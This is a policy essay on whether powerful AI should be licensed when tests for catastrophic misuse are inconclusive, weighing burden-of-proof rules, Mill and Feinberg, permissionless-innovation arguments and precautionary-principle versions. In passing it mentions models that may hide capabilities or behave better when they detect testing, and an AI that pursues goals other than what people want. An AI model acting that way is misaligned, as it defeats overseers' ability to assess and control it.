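# Default Rules for Licensing Powerful AI When Evidence of Harm Is Inconclusive

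## What a default rule decides when evidence is unclear

A default rule for powerful AI determines what a developer may do while nobody can show whether a system is dangerous. These systems are general-purpose models like those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Few companies build them. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) estimates that there are five to ten such companies in the United States and that a system costs hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. Experts disagree about whether such a model could help someone kill large numbers of people, and about how to find out beforehand.

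A liberty-first default allows development and release until someone shows enough evidence of harm, while a precautionary default restricts development or release until someone shows enough evidence of safety. Both allow a model that everyone agrees is harmless and stop one that is plainly dangerous. They lead to different decisions when the evidence is inconclusive and informed people therefore disagree about whether the risk is high enough to justify restriction.

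### One release under four rules

In a hypothetical case, a developer has finished a model and wants to release it in four days. Its own staff and an outside laboratory have spent three weeks testing whether the model could help a person with little training carry out a mass-casualty attack. They can neither show that it could nor rule it out.

Real developers have been close to this position. When Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4, it added protections against weapons-related use as a precaution, because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training develop such weapons. The hurried testing is realistic too. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), its biosecurity testers got access to the OpenAI model on October 26, received updated versions on November 6 and delivered their final report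 on November 13. OpenAI released the model on November 17.

If ordinary liability is the only rule, the developer alone decides whether the risk of releasing the model is worth taking. It need not tell anyone else that the tests were inconclusive. If an attack follows, the injured can sue, but they must usually persuade a court both that the model contributed to their injury and that the developer was careless. Under strict liability, the developer would owe damages even if it had not been careless, but the injured would still have to show that the model contributed to their injury. Either way, the law influences the release decision only through the developer's fear of having to pay damages later.

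A transparency rule requires developers to publish test results, safety plans or incident reports, but not to get permission before releasing a model. They can still release it on the planned date, but rival laboratories can repeat the tests, a hospital or bank can decide to delay using the model, and legislators know what the developer knows. Ball and Ramakrishnan think that reducing this kind of uncertainty is arguably the main task of AI regulation for now. However, publishing inconclusive results does little to protect people whom an attack might harm next month.

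Under the third rule, an agency can block a release after a finding of danger. The testers did not find danger, so officials have no grounds to act and the model is again released. The agency can reopen the matter if later evidence is more worrying, which helps when the developer runs the model on its own computers and can switch it off. It helps much less when the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, because anyone may have a copy by then.

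Only licensing changes the date when a developer may train or release a system, because the developer must first get permission from a public regulator. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, call this approval regulation, in which the regulator requires tests and then uses the results to decide whether the developer may proceed. If the regulator requires evidence of safety, inconclusive results count as a failure, and the developer must wait, test further or change the product.

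So the same test report leads to release under three of the rules and to delay under the fourth. The rules also affect how much developers test. Carpenter and Ezell point out that a regulator with a veto probably has a higher bar for release than the developer does, which gives the developer a reason to test more. An agency that can act only on a finding of danger may give developers a reason to test less, since a developer that doesn't test thoroughly won't supply that finding.

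### Burden, standard and silence

People debating licensing tend to argue about the burden of proof, which determines which side loses if the evidence is not good enough. Radford, in *Statistical Error and Legal Error*, shows why this burden matters by quoting Justice Sandra Day O'Connor of the US Supreme Court on libel suits in which no court can establish whether a statement was true: "it is in those cases that the burden of proof is dispositive."

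Besides assigning the burden, a proof rule sets the standard of proof, which is how strong the evidence must be for the side that carries the burden. Kaplow (2012), in *Burden of Proof*, explains that the strictness of this standard determines how errors divide between wrongly acting and wrongly failing to act. For AI, the first error is restricting a system that would have been safe (a false alarm), and the second is permitting a system that turns out to be dangerous (a missed harm). Unless the evidence improves, no standard can eliminate both errors.

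Page (1983), in *On the Meaning of the Preponderance Test in Judicial Regulation*, imagines a drug that relieves nausea in pregnancy but may cause birth defects. Its benefits are worth $300 million, and the birth defects would cost $1 billion. If a court holds the maker liable, firms will keep similar drugs off the market; otherwise they will sell them. Page argues that society loses least when the court restricts such drugs once the probability of harm passes 30 percent, the ratio of benefit to harm, instead of the 50 percent civil courts ordinarily require.

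Page then supposes 1,000 cases of this kind. Given the evidence, the probability of harm is 10 percent in 300 of them, 40 percent in 500 and 80 percent in 200. Page calculates the expected errors for the 30 percent standard, and the same arithmetic gives the other rows.

| Who must show what | Drugs restricted | False alarms | Missed harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objector: harm is more than 50% likely | 200 | 40 | 230 |
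| Maker: safety is more than 50% likely | 200 | 40 | 230 |
| Objector: harm is more than 30% likely | 700 | 340 | 30 |
| Objector: harm is more than 95% likely | 0 | 0 | 390 |
| Maker: safety is more than 95% likely | 1,000 | 610 | 0 |

With a 50 percent standard of proof, moving the burden from objector to maker changes nothing, because the burden would matter only in an exact tie. Leaving the burden where it is and lowering the standard to 30 percent reverses 500 decisions. That adds 300 false alarms at $300 million each and prevents 200 missed harms at $700 million each (the $1 billion of injury less the benefits of the drug). At 95 percent, the burden decides every case. Requiring developers to "show safety" therefore means little until someone sets a standard of proof. No model will pass if the developer must prove that nobody could ever misuse it, but most will pass if a reasonable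 argument is enough.

Page shows that the ordinary standard, which asks whether the risk is "more likely than not" too high, also tends to be too lax when the harm is very large and the evidence is weak. Suppose six of ten equally credible advisers put the chance of catastrophe from a release at one in a million, the other four put it at one in a thousand, and the regulator would stop a release at one in ten thousand. The risk is then more likely than not below the limit, yet the average of the ten estimates is about four in ten thousand, four times the limit.

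The standard of evidence can also vary with what the regulator proposes to do. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) object to postponing transparency measures for lack of evidence, because a government would get the evidence through those measures. They quote an opposing group of seventeen researchers who want a high evidentiary standard for "highly committal" policy. A person could hold both positions, requiring little evidence for a duty to publish and a great deal for a ban.

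In the invented case, an agency with two biologists and a backlog might also fail to answer the developer's application by the first of the month. Permit laws differ on what happens next. Under South Coast AQMD's *Rule 215. Permits Deemed Denied* (1976), a Californian air-quality rule, an applicant who hears nothing in time may treat the application as denied and appeal. Under a New York permit law that FindLaw reproduces, the applicant can notify the department that it has missed its deadline, and gets the permit if five more working days pass without a decision.

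American law on new chemicals has moved away from treating an agency's silence as approval. The U.S. Code (2011) required makers to give the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) 90 days' notice. If the agency raised no issue in that time, Bloomberg Environment explains, it dropped the case and manufacture could begin. Congress changed the law in 2016, and the agency must now issue a determination on each new chemical before it reaches the market. EPA (2016) noted that the agency can act solely because information is insufficient. An AI license that treated silence as approval would work much like a power to block models, since an overworked agency would let them through by doing nothing.

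### Three kinds of inconclusive evidence

How much "no evidence of danger" should reassure a regulator depends on how likely the tests were to find the danger if it was there. Suppose a regulator believes before testing that a model has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous, and that the test never flags a safe model. If the test catches nine in ten dangerous models, a clean result lowers the chance to about 1 percent. If it catches half, the chance falls to about 5 percent. If it catches none, the chance stays at 10 percent, however many times the developer runs the test.

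Evidence is sometimes unclear because there is too little data. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks in a real laboratory, about half of them with AI models as well as the internet. The tasks modeled the steps needed to produce a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without. Nine successes are too few to show whether AI helped. The 95 percent interval for the ratio between the groups' success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have greatly lowered the success rate or more than doubled it. A larger trial would narrow that range. The result is still evidence against very large effects, at least for the models of mid-2025, which newer models have since surpassed.

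A clean record can be too short to show that a technology is safe. Casper and colleagues recall that the space shuttle Challenger had nine successful launches before the one that destroyed it, and that this record helped engineers discount warnings. A shuttle with a 10 percent chance of failing on each flight would still have about a 39 percent chance of completing nine in a row.

Conflicting data are a different problem, and more of the same data may not solve it. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, also compared novices with and without AI, using models from roughly the same period, but on problems solved at a computer. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it, and on three of the four task sets with an expert comparison they beat experts who had only the internet. This result may not contradict the laboratory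 trial, since answering questions about virology and keeping cells alive are different skills. A regulator would then need to know which skill limits an attacker, and neither study measured that. Reporting only that "the evidence is mixed" leaves out a large positive finding.

The third kind is the worst because it looks like good news. The tests came back clean, but they could not have found the danger. Carpenter and Ezell give an example from finance, where supervisors stress-tested institutions before the 2008 crisis but did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. They see the same weakness in red-teaming, or attacking a model to find its faults, since testers try scenarios that people have already imagined. A model may also behave better under test than in use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among the limits of its assessment that the company's models might have stronger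 covert capabilities, and might notice more often that someone is testing them, than the company believes. Repeating such a test makes people more confident but gives them no new information. The developer in the invented case needs a different test, and a delay that produces only more runs of the old one helps very little.

### Who bears the undecided case

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, refers to "uninvolved third parties". Here, a third party is someone who neither builds nor chooses to use a system but can be hurt by it. If the model in the hypothetical case does help an attacker, most of the dead will be third parties, such as commuters who never accepted the developer's terms or saw its test report. Under the liberty-first default, they bear the risk of a missed harm for as long as the evidence is unclear.

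Defenders of that default can reply that it leaves things as they are. Courts tend to reason similarly. Page quotes a standard handbook on evidence, which assigns most burdens to the plaintiff as the party who "generally seeks to change the present state of affairs." But it is not obvious who is changing things here, since a ban alters what the developer may lawfully do and a release alters what a stranger with bad intentions can do. Another factor in the handbook is which side has readier access to the facts, and this favors placing the burden on the developer. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses this factor to argue for moving the burden, on the ground that developers should fully understand the threat from their products before they sell them.

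The precautionary default is not neutral either. If the model is in fact safe, the developer loses sales, and everyone who would have gained from the model goes without it in the meantime. Some of those people are customers who were ready to accept the risk to themselves. Others, such as a patient whose doctors would have found a treatment sooner with the model, had no more say in the delay than the commuters had in the release.

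## The argument that AI development should be free unless harm is shown

The liberty-first default draws on an older idea that anyone who wants to stop another adult from acting owes a reason. John Stuart Mill gave this idea its best-known form in *On Liberty* (1859), where he argued that society may use force against an adult only to prevent harm to other people. Philosophers now call this the harm principle. Johnson, Ndlovu and colleagues (2024), in *Coercive public health policies need context-specific ethical justifications*, note that readers sometimes mistake it for a rule that preventing harm always justifies force. Mill rejected that rule, pointing out that someone who wins a competitive examination hurts the losers, and society rightly allows it.

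### Mill on selling poisons

Mill applied his principle to poison. If people bought it only to commit murder, he would have banned its manufacture. But people also needed it for useful purposes, and a restriction aimed at murderers would affect legitimate buyers too. He accepted that governments may act before a crime happens, but thought they would abuse this power more easily than the power to punish, because almost any freedom can fairly be described as making some crime easier.

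In March 1856 a writer in The Spectator wanted to forbid sales of poison unless the buyer brought a magistrate's permit stating the buyer's name and the exact quantity. Mill considered a similar rule, a doctor's certificate for every purchase, and rejected it because it would make poison "sometimes impossible, always expensive" to get for legitimate uses. He preferred a register, which would barely hinder honest buyers but would make a poisoner easier to trace. The seller would record the time of sale, the buyer's name and address, the product and quantity, and the buyer's stated purpose. A buyer without a prescription might also have to bring a witness.

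The certificate is like a license and the register is like a transparency rule, so Mill's reason for preferring the register also applies to AI. Requiring a license burdens every applicant, including the harmless majority, while requiring a record mainly burdens people with something to hide.

The register may suit a new AI model less well than it suited poison, though. Everyone knew that arsenic kills, so the open question was what the buyer intended. With a new model, people may not know whether the product is dangerous at all, and they can't find out from a list of customers. The register also deters poisoners because they fear being caught after a death, which is weak protection if a single misuse of a model could kill thousands of people. Nobody can keep such a register for a model whose weights are public.

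### Feinberg's presumption and his rules for risk

In *Harm to Others* (1984), the American philosopher Joel Feinberg turned Mill's idea into a rule about who must give reasons. Edwards explains in *Harm Principles* that Feinberg begins with a presumption in favor of liberty, which lawmakers can rebut only with certain kinds of reason. Preventing harm to others is always one of them. It supports a criminal law if the law would probably reduce the harm and there is probably no other means that would work as well without doing more damage to other values. By that test, the case for requiring a license is weak if a transparency rule would prevent as much harm.

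In his synopsis in *Harm to Self* (1986), Feinberg defines "harm" narrowly as a setback to someone's interests that also violates that person's rights. A customer who knowingly accepts a risk is therefore not harmed in this sense if things go wrong, but a stranger killed in an attack is.

In *The Interest in Liberty on the Scales* (1978), Feinberg also included the "unreasonable risk of harm" among the reasons for coercion that hardly anyone would dispute. *Harm to Others* later added maxims for judging when a risk is unreasonable. The graver a possible harm is, the less probable it needs to be to justify a prohibition. The more valuable the dangerous conduct is to the actor and to others, the more reasonable it is to run the risk. For extremely valuable conduct, Feinberg would accept risks up to the point of clear and present danger.

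Feinberg doesn't use arithmetic as Page does, but the first of these maxims also allows restriction when harm is much less likely than not. His presumption puts the burden of proof on those who want to restrict, but how much proof they need depends on the stakes. A defender of AI who demands proof that harm is likely therefore asks for more than Feinberg did.

The defender's best reply comes from the maxim about value. If AI will bring cures and cheap expertise, developing it may count as extremely valuable conduct, and an inconclusive test hardly shows a clear and present danger. I think this is a good reply to a ban, but it is weaker against a license, because a two-month delay loses only two months of the benefits.

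Duff and Marshall (2015), in *'Abstract Endangerment', Two Harm Principles, and Two Routes to Criminalisation*, show why a rule can be legitimate even if it holds up a developer whose model is harmless, which may seem unfair. They distinguish two principles. The first gives lawmakers reason to prohibit harmful conduct, and the second gives them reason to prohibit conduct when doing so prevents harm. Speed limits rest on the second, since some drivers who break them endanger nobody. Feinberg himself described licensing as the "middle road" for activities like owning firearms, which are often harmless individually but harmful in aggregate, though he added that it "often has severe difficulties of its own."

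### From persons to companies

Mill and Feinberg were mainly concerned with individuals, whereas the developers that would need a license are mostly large companies. Mill did not give sellers the same protection. He wrote that trade is "a social act", which in principle puts it under society's jurisdiction. He favored free trade on the separate ground that it produces cheap and good products, and he thought restrictions on it were wrong "solely because they do not really produce the results" they are meant to produce. On this view, a company cannot appeal to individual liberty to object to a restriction on production that achieves its purpose.

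Buyers may have a personal liberty claim against licensing. Mill argued that rules making a product hard to obtain, such as restrictions on poisons, infringe the buyer's liberty rather than the seller's. A licensing requirement that keeps a model off the market therefore needs a justification that the model's would-be users could accept. In the United States, it may also have to survive a free-speech challenge. Hobbyists and academics who build models have a personal claim too, although few of them could pay for training at the scale that licensing proposals target.

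Feinberg's presumption has a different limit, because he confined his theory to criminal law. According to *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, he thought criminal law's condemnation and heavy penalties made its coercion different in kind from that of a tax. His theory would therefore cover a licensing law that threatens engineers with prison, but largely not one enforced through refused permits and civil fines. Duff and Marshall point out that Mill's principle covers all kinds of coercion.

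So the moral presumption protects companies less than it protects people. The companies' defenders need to show that licenses work badly, and most of them try to.

### What regulators know and what experiments teach

In *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (Technology Liberation Front, 2022), the policy analyst Adam Thierer argued for "permissionless innovation", under which the law treats a new technology as "innocent until proven guilty." In 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked Congress for a new agency that would license companies before they developed AI on a significant scale. *AI's Future*, an essay in Law & Liberty, responded that the agency would slow research and leave Americans less safe. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) argues for relying on existing general law over nearly all technology-specific statutes.

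These writers draw on four premises that a reader can accept or reject separately: regulators don't know enough to judge in advance, experiments produce the missing knowledge, courts can act after harm occurs, and licenses favor established firms.

Dickinson bases the first point on the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that good central decisions require local and changing information that officials cannot gather. Dickinson writes that an AI regulator has to guess where the technology is going and set rules while the questions they address are still changing. The Law & Liberty essayist argues that a detailed safety code would soon be out of date, but a vague standard would give officials so much discretion that investors could not predict which research officials would stop. Bad rules also stay in place. Thierer cites a 2017 survey by the consultancy Deloitte, which found that 68 percent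 of US federal regulations had never been updated.

Officials also have lopsided incentives. They will take the blame for licensing a product that causes trouble but hear little about blocking one that would have done great good, because the public does not notice a company that never existed. Law & Liberty's essayist therefore expects them to be far too cautious and raise many false alarms.

Lack of knowledge is a strong objection to requiring a license before training. Nobody can say exactly what a model will do before it exists, and the essayist notes that ChatGPT's abilities surprised even its makers, so an applicant would have little information to submit. The objection is weaker for a license before release, because testers can examine the finished model and the regulator can make the developer supply the results. The surprise of ChatGPT's makers is also a reason to doubt the developer's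 own judgment. If the official and the developer are both guessing, Hayek's argument doesn't show that the developer should make the final decision about a risk to strangers.

The second premise is that people learn what is dangerous by trying things. Thierer argues that a rule against trials also blocks the learning that would make a product safer, and that rules written in advance miss harms nobody foresaw. Delay can also cause deaths. *Regulators Should Allow the Greatest Space for AI Innovation*, an earlier defense of permissionless innovation in Communications of the ACM, reports a model of driverless cars in which a 5 percent regulatory delay leads to 15,500 additional road deaths and a 25 percent delay to 112,400. These figures depend on how much safer the cars are than human drivers, which a regulator would want to test.

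Thierer borrows a phrase from the writer Virginia Postrel, who called mistakes "the correctable by-products of experimentation." The argument depends on the mistakes being correctable. Bad tax advice from a chatbot usually is, because customers complain, the company fixes the problem, and the next version is better. A developer could also learn from a mass-casualty attack, but only after it had killed people who never agreed to take part in the experiment. Experiments can also be done in stages. Thierer himself quotes the writer Kevin Kelly on testing technologies in laboratories, prototypes and pilot programs, and a license that applied only to general release would not restrict most of those stages.

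### Courts after the harm

Dickinson would rely on existing law instead of new statutes, above all tort law, under which injured people sue for damages, but also contract and criminal law: "Fraud is still fraud. Harm is still harm." Thierer adds class actions, product recalls and consumer protection. This approach has an advantage over licensing because courts can examine actual injuries instead of forecasts, and a developer whose product hurts nobody never has to ask an official for permission.

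The approach works best when money can make up for the loss and the seller can withdraw the product. Neither condition holds for a deadly attack carried out with a model whose weights are public.

The Law & Liberty essayist also concedes that existing law has no answer to an AI that escapes human control and destroys or dominates humanity. The essayist doubts this threat, arguing that an AI would have no motive for malice and that a superintelligent one could hardly be ignorant enough to wipe people out by mistake. This overlooks a third possibility, that a system could understand what people want and still pursue something else.

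Thierer would reserve the most extreme precautionary controls for harms that are "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic" or a direct threat to life, and he includes autonomous weapons in this group. He joins the items with "or", so read literally, a potential catastrophe would qualify even if it were improbable. But he also says that critics must prove a risk by proper analysis, and he defends the exception by saying that the catastrophic consequences are "abundantly clear."

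The two readings lead to opposite results for a model with inconclusive tests. If a credible possibility of catastrophe is enough, the exception covers the models that licensing proposals are about, and Thierer's position is closer to his opponents' than it sounds. If the danger must be clear, the exception covers only systems that a liberty-first regulator would restrict anyway. Thierer is surely right that the "vast majority" of AI technologies are nothing like grenades or time bombs, but that doesn't settle how to treat the few that might be.

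### Who gains from a license

The fourth premise is that licensing favors established companies over startups, because they can afford the lawyers and lobbyists to get through the process more easily. The Law & Liberty essayist notes that Altman's own company would be among them. Dickinson gives the standard economic explanation that a badly designed rule brings large benefits to a few firms and spreads its costs thinly over everyone else, so the firms organize to shape it and the public doesn't.

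How much this matters depends on whom the license covers. Lawmakers could exempt nearly all startups by setting a compute threshold, so that the rule applies only above a certain amount of training computation. For companies above the threshold, an application might add little to what they already spend on a system. But the rule would still apply to a well-funded newcomer trying to overtake the leaders, the competitor they have most reason to fear.

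The AI researcher Jeremy Howard is more worried about power than prices. His *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) argues that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose tool, whether a pen or an AI model, will never do harm. A regulator that insists on safety will therefore push developers to keep the full model to themselves and offer everyone else a narrow, supervised service. If AI becomes as powerful as the advocates of licensing expect, the few people with full access could become more powerful than any state. The licensing board would be "potentially the most powerful group in the world" because it would decide who gets that access.

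Howard would instead regulate risky uses, such as those in medicine, and make people disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure. He would require safety checks before some of those connections, so even his alternative is partly precautionary.

This objection is more serious than the one about startups because it gets stronger as AI gets more dangerous. Howard also warns that the effects of such regulation may be impossible to undo. Anyone who favors caution about irreversible harms has to count a permanent concentration of power as one.

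Still, some of his supporting claims are doubtful. The cost of training already limits the most capable models to a few companies, and abolishing licenses would not change that unless those companies also published their weights. Howard hopes they will, because he thinks many more people would then use AI to protect than to attack. His example is cybersecurity, where a defender can send out a software fix in hours. But defending a population against a new pathogen takes much longer, and one attacker may be enough to start an outbreak.

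He also argues that developing a model cannot be harmful, because a model cannot cause harm until someone uses it. But developers use their models well before release, for instance in tests on real computer systems or in their own research. A rule that began with public release would not cover these uses.

While Howard fears giving a licensing board too much power, Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, fears that licensing could give companies an excuse. She told The Verge that it could turn into a "superficial checkbox exercise", in which companies announce that they have a license and carry on without "any real liability when these systems go wrong." Both could be right about the same agency if it treated newcomers with suspicion but routinely renewed the licenses of familiar firms. Lawmakers could reduce the problem West describes by stating that a license is no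 defense in court. Howard's concern is harder to address through legislation, since any board that can refuse a developer has some of the power he objects to.

### Uncertainty as a reason to proceed

In March 2023, the economist Tyler Cowen argued on his blog, Marginal Revolution, that AI development should go ahead even though nobody could predict its effects, just as nobody could have predicted those of the printing press when it was new. He thought people in rich countries had grown used to an unusually stable period of history, which AI was ending. He called human extinction a distant possibility, but said the same of every other specific future. He favored going ahead partly because he thought stagnation had its own dangers and partly because he expected China to continue if America stopped.

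Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, accused Cowen of the "safe uncertainty fallacy," which is to argue that because a situation is too uncertain for anyone to predict anything about it, everything will be fine. As a counterexample, Alexander imagined an alien starship on its way to Earth. Nobody would know what the aliens intended, but few people would take that as a reason to relax.

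Alexander is right about one part of Cowen's argument. Any single detailed story about the future is improbable, including a story of disaster. But many disasters are possible, and their probabilities add up, so calling each one distant doesn't show that the total is small. Alexander's charge is unfair to Cowen's position as a whole, though. Cowen expected upheaval and did not promise a happy ending. He compared the choices he thought were available and judged that stopping was either impossible or worse. That judgment could be wrong, but it depends on claims about China and stagnation, and one can look for evidence about both. It would be just as bad to infer the opposite, that AI must be deadly because nobody can predict it.

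The Law & Liberty essayist draws a more modest conclusion from ignorance, arguing that any existential threat from AI is still some way off and that rules aimed at it should wait until it is closer, when regulators will better understand which research is dangerous. This argument supports postponing licensing but not ruling it out, and it weakens as models become more capable. It also assumes that regulators will learn in the meantime, so even those who accept it have reason to want the transparency measures that Casper and colleagues would not postpone.

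## The argument that developers should show safety first

Uncertainty about harm can also be a reason to restrict an activity. The precautionary principle, which grew out of West German environmental policy in the 1970s, allows a government to do so before scientists have established that the activity is harmful. Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, counts more than twenty definitions of the principle. The developer in the hypothetical case, whose tests neither found danger nor ruled it out, could release its model under some of these definitions but not others.

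### Three versions of the principle

The best-known version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Six years later, the Science and Environmental Health Network convened 32 scientists, philosophers, lawyers and activists at Wingspread, a conference center in Wisconsin, where they agreed on a stricter version. The network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998) gives the text. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) is longer and explains how officials should apply the principle.

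| Version | Trigger | What it requires | Burden of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Nations, 1992 | Threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage | Governments must not use scientific uncertainty to postpone cost-effective measures | Not mentioned |
| SEHN, 1998 | Threats of harm to health or the environment | Precautionary measures, chosen in an open process that includes the people affected and considers alternatives | On whoever proposes the activity |
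| European Commission, 2000 | A possible danger that scientists have identified but cannot assess with enough certainty | A political decision on whether to act; any measures must be proportionate, weigh costs and benefits, and stay open to review | Case by case, but on the producer where a product needs approval before sale |

Principle 15 is the standard example of the weak form, under which uncertainty does not justify inaction. It covers only the environment, but under a similar rule for AI, an agency could not ignore a developer's inconclusive tests just because nobody had proved a danger. The agency could still allow the release but require the developer to publish the results or check customers' identities, if that reduced the risk at a reasonable cost.

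The Wingspread version is stronger because the developer loses if the evidence stays inconclusive. SEHN explained that those responsible for an activity "must vouch for its harmlessness". In its simplest form, strong precaution means no action until someone has shown safety. Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, defines it a little more loosely, as a presumption in favor of regulating serious threats. The proponent of the activity must overcome this presumption, which is the opposite of Feinberg's. Sachs argues that the burden gives firms a reason to study their products before anyone gets hurt, and that people who profit from an activity that could cause widespread harm owe the public a justification.

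The European Commission's guidelines fall between the two. They allow officials to respond to an uncertain risk by funding research, warning the public or doing nothing. According to EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, consumers must usually demonstrate that a product is dangerous, except for medicines, pesticides and food additives. A legislature that wanted a precautionary default for AI would have to add powerful models to that list. The Commission also wants officials to consider the views of a credible minority of scientists, which matters for AI because experts disagree. It does not accept budget constraints as an excuse for long delays in reassessing a risk, so the understaffed agency in the hypothetical case could not keep the developer waiting indefinitely.

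Versions of the precautionary principle also differ in the precaution they prescribe. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein 2003) describes four types that Richard Stewart distinguished. The mildest is only that uncertainty should not rule out regulation. The second keeps an activity some margin below the level at which anyone has found or predicted harm. The third and fourth both put the burden of proof on the proponent, but the third requires the best available safety technology and the fourth prohibits the activity. If a developer could not show that its AI model was safe, the third would allow release with the best known safeguards, and the fourth would forbid release. A legislature can therefore put the burden of proof on developers without banning the models of those who fail to meet it.

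### Sunstein's objection

Sunstein accepts the weak form, which he calls a truism but a useful reply to people who demand certainty before acting. He rejects the strong form, which he takes to require regulation whenever a possible risk passes a minimal test of scientific plausibility, even if the evidence is speculative and regulation is expensive. He objects that this rule forbids every option, including regulation, because every option creates some risk.

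One of Sunstein's examples is arsenic in American drinking water. A proposal to cut the limit from 50 to 10 parts per billion would have cost more than $200 million a year and might have saved anywhere from five to over a hundred lives annually. Leaving the limit alone was therefore risky, but the head of the EPA worried that treatment costs would close some local water systems and drive people to private wells with even more arsenic. Similarly, a country that bans nuclear power may burn more coal. Sunstein argues that the strong form seems to give guidance only because people overlook some risks. For instance, they mind losses more than missed gains and fear new dangers more than familiar ones.

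The same problem arises with the model, because releasing it might help an attacker, while holding it back might deprive a patient of a treatment or send customers to a rival model with weaker safeguards. If every possible risk to health triggers the principle, the agency may neither allow the release nor delay it.

Sachs replies that Sunstein attacks a caricature based on some of the most extreme definitions. He points out that American law already puts the burden of proof on applicants for new medicines, pesticides and thousands of local permits, and that the officials who run these programs are not paralyzed.

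This is a good answer to the charge that strong precaution gives no guidance. A licensing law names the activity that needs permission, so an agency that receives an unconvincing application knows to withhold permission. But the law provides this guidance by treating the danger of release, and not the danger of delay, as a trigger for precaution. That choice needs a justification, and the existence of similar laws isn't one. Sachs accepts that regulators should consider such tradeoffs, and suggests that a legislature could let applicants win by showing that the benefits outweigh the harms. The developer could then include the patient's interest in its application.

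### When to reason from the worst case

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner offered a different justification in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), by limiting the precautionary principle to situations in which it makes sense to plan for the worst. The underlying rule, maximin, is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Applied everywhere, maximin would be absurd, since it would rule out even crossing a road. Gardiner therefore adopted three conditions from the political philosopher John Rawls. The people deciding must lack reliable probabilities, they must care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees, and the other options must have outcomes they cannot accept.

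Gardiner added that the outcomes must be realistic. Hopster notes that other philosophers impose similar limits, which Henry Shue called an "anti-paranoia requirement". Without such a limit, somebody could always defeat a precaution by imagining a disaster it might cause.

The hypothetical release comes close to meeting these conditions for a two-month delay. The tests gave no reliable probability, and a mass-casualty attack is unacceptable. Whether such an attack is realistic depends on what attackers lack and what the model can supply, so a regulator should ask for evidence of both rather than rely on a frightening scenario. The condition about gains is the hardest to meet. Most customers would lose little by waiting two months, but a patient who might die in that time would lose a great deal. If the delay became indefinite, many more people would be in the patient's position, and Gardiner's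 argument would no longer clearly support the delay.

Some philosophers doubt that even this limited principle works. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes Gardiner's claim to have captured common intuitions about precaution, and proposes several practices, drawn from navigation, that cannot be ranked as weaker or stronger. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* makes a more technical objection. Martin Peterson had published proofs that rules giving priority to avoiding the worst case conflict with other plausible requirements of rational choice. Defenders replied that the proofs did not cover cases without usable probabilities, or with values that people cannot compare. The article extends the proofs to both. Gardiner had such cases in mind, so his conditions make maximin more reasonable, but the objection still applies.

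### Applying the rule to the precaution itself

Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), answers Sunstein more directly. Steel requires precautions to be proportionate, meaning consistent and efficient. A precaution is consistent if the version of the principle that justifies it does not also count against it. Efficiency means that regulators should prefer the less costly of the consistent precautions. Steel's idea of consistency is stricter than the Commission's, which only requires officials to treat similar risks alike.

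To apply Steel's test, the agency must first say how much evidence of danger it needs. If any conceivable route to mass death is enough, the rule forbids the release, but it also forbids the delay, because someone can conceive of a plague that only this model could have stopped. The rule then fails, as Sunstein predicted. Suppose instead that the agency requires a scientifically credible route, with some evidence for each step. If biologists can describe such a route from the model to an attack, and nobody can describe one from a two-month delay to a comparable disaster, the rule supports the delay without also forbidding it.

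A permanent worldwide ban on advanced AI would be harder to justify. Over several decades, it could plausibly lead to deaths that better medicine or pandemic defenses would have prevented. To be consistent, regulators would have to take those deaths as seriously as the ones an attack might cause.

Efficiency may also rule out the delay. Keeping the model on the developer's own computers, blocking dangerous requests and monitoring accounts may reduce the risk as much as waiting would, at a lower cost. A developer that plans to publish the weights cannot offer this alternative. Steel's approach therefore supports different decisions about the same model depending on how the developer releases it. People can still disagree about which routes to disaster are credible, but evidence can settle some of that disagreement.

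### Precaution in proposals for AI

In *Licensing High-Risk Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale propose that developers bear the burden of proof before deployment. A firm would have to show a licensing agency that a high-risk system is secure, accurate, non-discriminatory, appropriate for its purpose and correctable. They call this justification, and it covers more than safety because a system that injures nobody can still be unfair or serve an illegitimate purpose. For the hypothetical model, the security requirement would matter most. The proposal suits a system that screens job applicants better than a general-purpose model, because an agency must know a system's purpose to judge whether the system is appropriate for it.

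In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, the law professors Druzin, Boute and Ramsden focus on the duties of governments instead of developers. They accept that there is no scientific consensus on how likely AI is to cause human extinction, but argue that the stakes are high enough for countries to have a legal duty to reduce the risk. They base this duty on the precautionary principle, which they treat as a general principle of international law, so that uncertainty cannot excuse a government for doing nothing. They also base it on the human right to life, which they argue obliges governments to protect people actively as well as to refrain from killing them.

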